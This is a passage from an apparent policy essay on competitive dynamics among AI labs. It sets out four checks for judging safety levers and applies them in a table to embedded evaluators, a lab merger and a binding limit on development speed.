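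Anthropic's example may also both help and harm safety. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This influence is stronger when Anthropic leads, but Amodei admits that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence doesn't justify the speedup, because Anthropic's own safety standards are still far too low.

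Better records would help separate these effects. If evaluators inside several companies had noted each company's training plans before September, they could now check which plans changed and ask why. Without such records, outsiders have to compare what companies did with guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

Earlier technologies provide only limited evidence about AI, since the missile race and the nuclear programmes differed from it in many ways at once. Waiting for better evidence may also leave AI harder to change. Han and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until people use it widely, but by then it is hard to change.

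### Judging a proposed lever

An outsider can still make a reasonable judgement by checking four things:

1. **The mechanism.** State which belief, cost or reward the lever would change, and why that would lead a competitor to take more care. "More transparency" is too vague, because evidence that a rival has slowed down and evidence that it is close behind can have opposite effects.
2. **The condition that reverses it.** Find out when the same mechanism would add danger, and whether anyone can tell if that condition holds.
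3. **Rivals' responses.** Work out what the other competitors would do next, including those the measure does not bind.
4. **Robustness and reversibility.** Prefer a step that helps, or at least does no harm, under several accounts of how a disaster would happen. If its effect depends on a disputed assumption, prefer a step that can be undone.

The table applies these checks to three proposals.

| | Embedded evaluators | A merger of leading labs | A binding limit on speed |
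|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | Rivals learn sooner whether a lab has sped up | Fewer rivals compete for the prize | No lab can get ahead by hurrying |
| **What could reverse it** | Reports reveal that rivals are close, or that one is racing | Capability matters a great deal and is private | Safety knowledge grows too slowly to make up for longer exposure |
| **How rivals may respond** | Offer the same access, or race if they discover a speed-up | Foreign labs keep competing | Hide research or move it abroad |
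| **How easily it can be undone** | Access can end, but published findings remain public | With difficulty | A legislature can repeal the limit or set an end date |

Embedded evaluators do fairly well on the fourth check. They can make pacing possible in the Fudenberg and Koh model and lower the risk in Gan's model if their findings lead to more safety work. A precaution based on the 2013 model is to report on a lab's speed and safety practices without publishing a detailed comparison of capabilities.

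A limit on speed could do more good, but it depends more on assumptions that nobody has confirmed. A trial period would let evaluators see whether labs use the time for safety and whether unregulated rivals catch up. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of this kind, and the company can drop it if it fails. A merger is much harder to reverse because the teams would still know one another's capabilities after separating.
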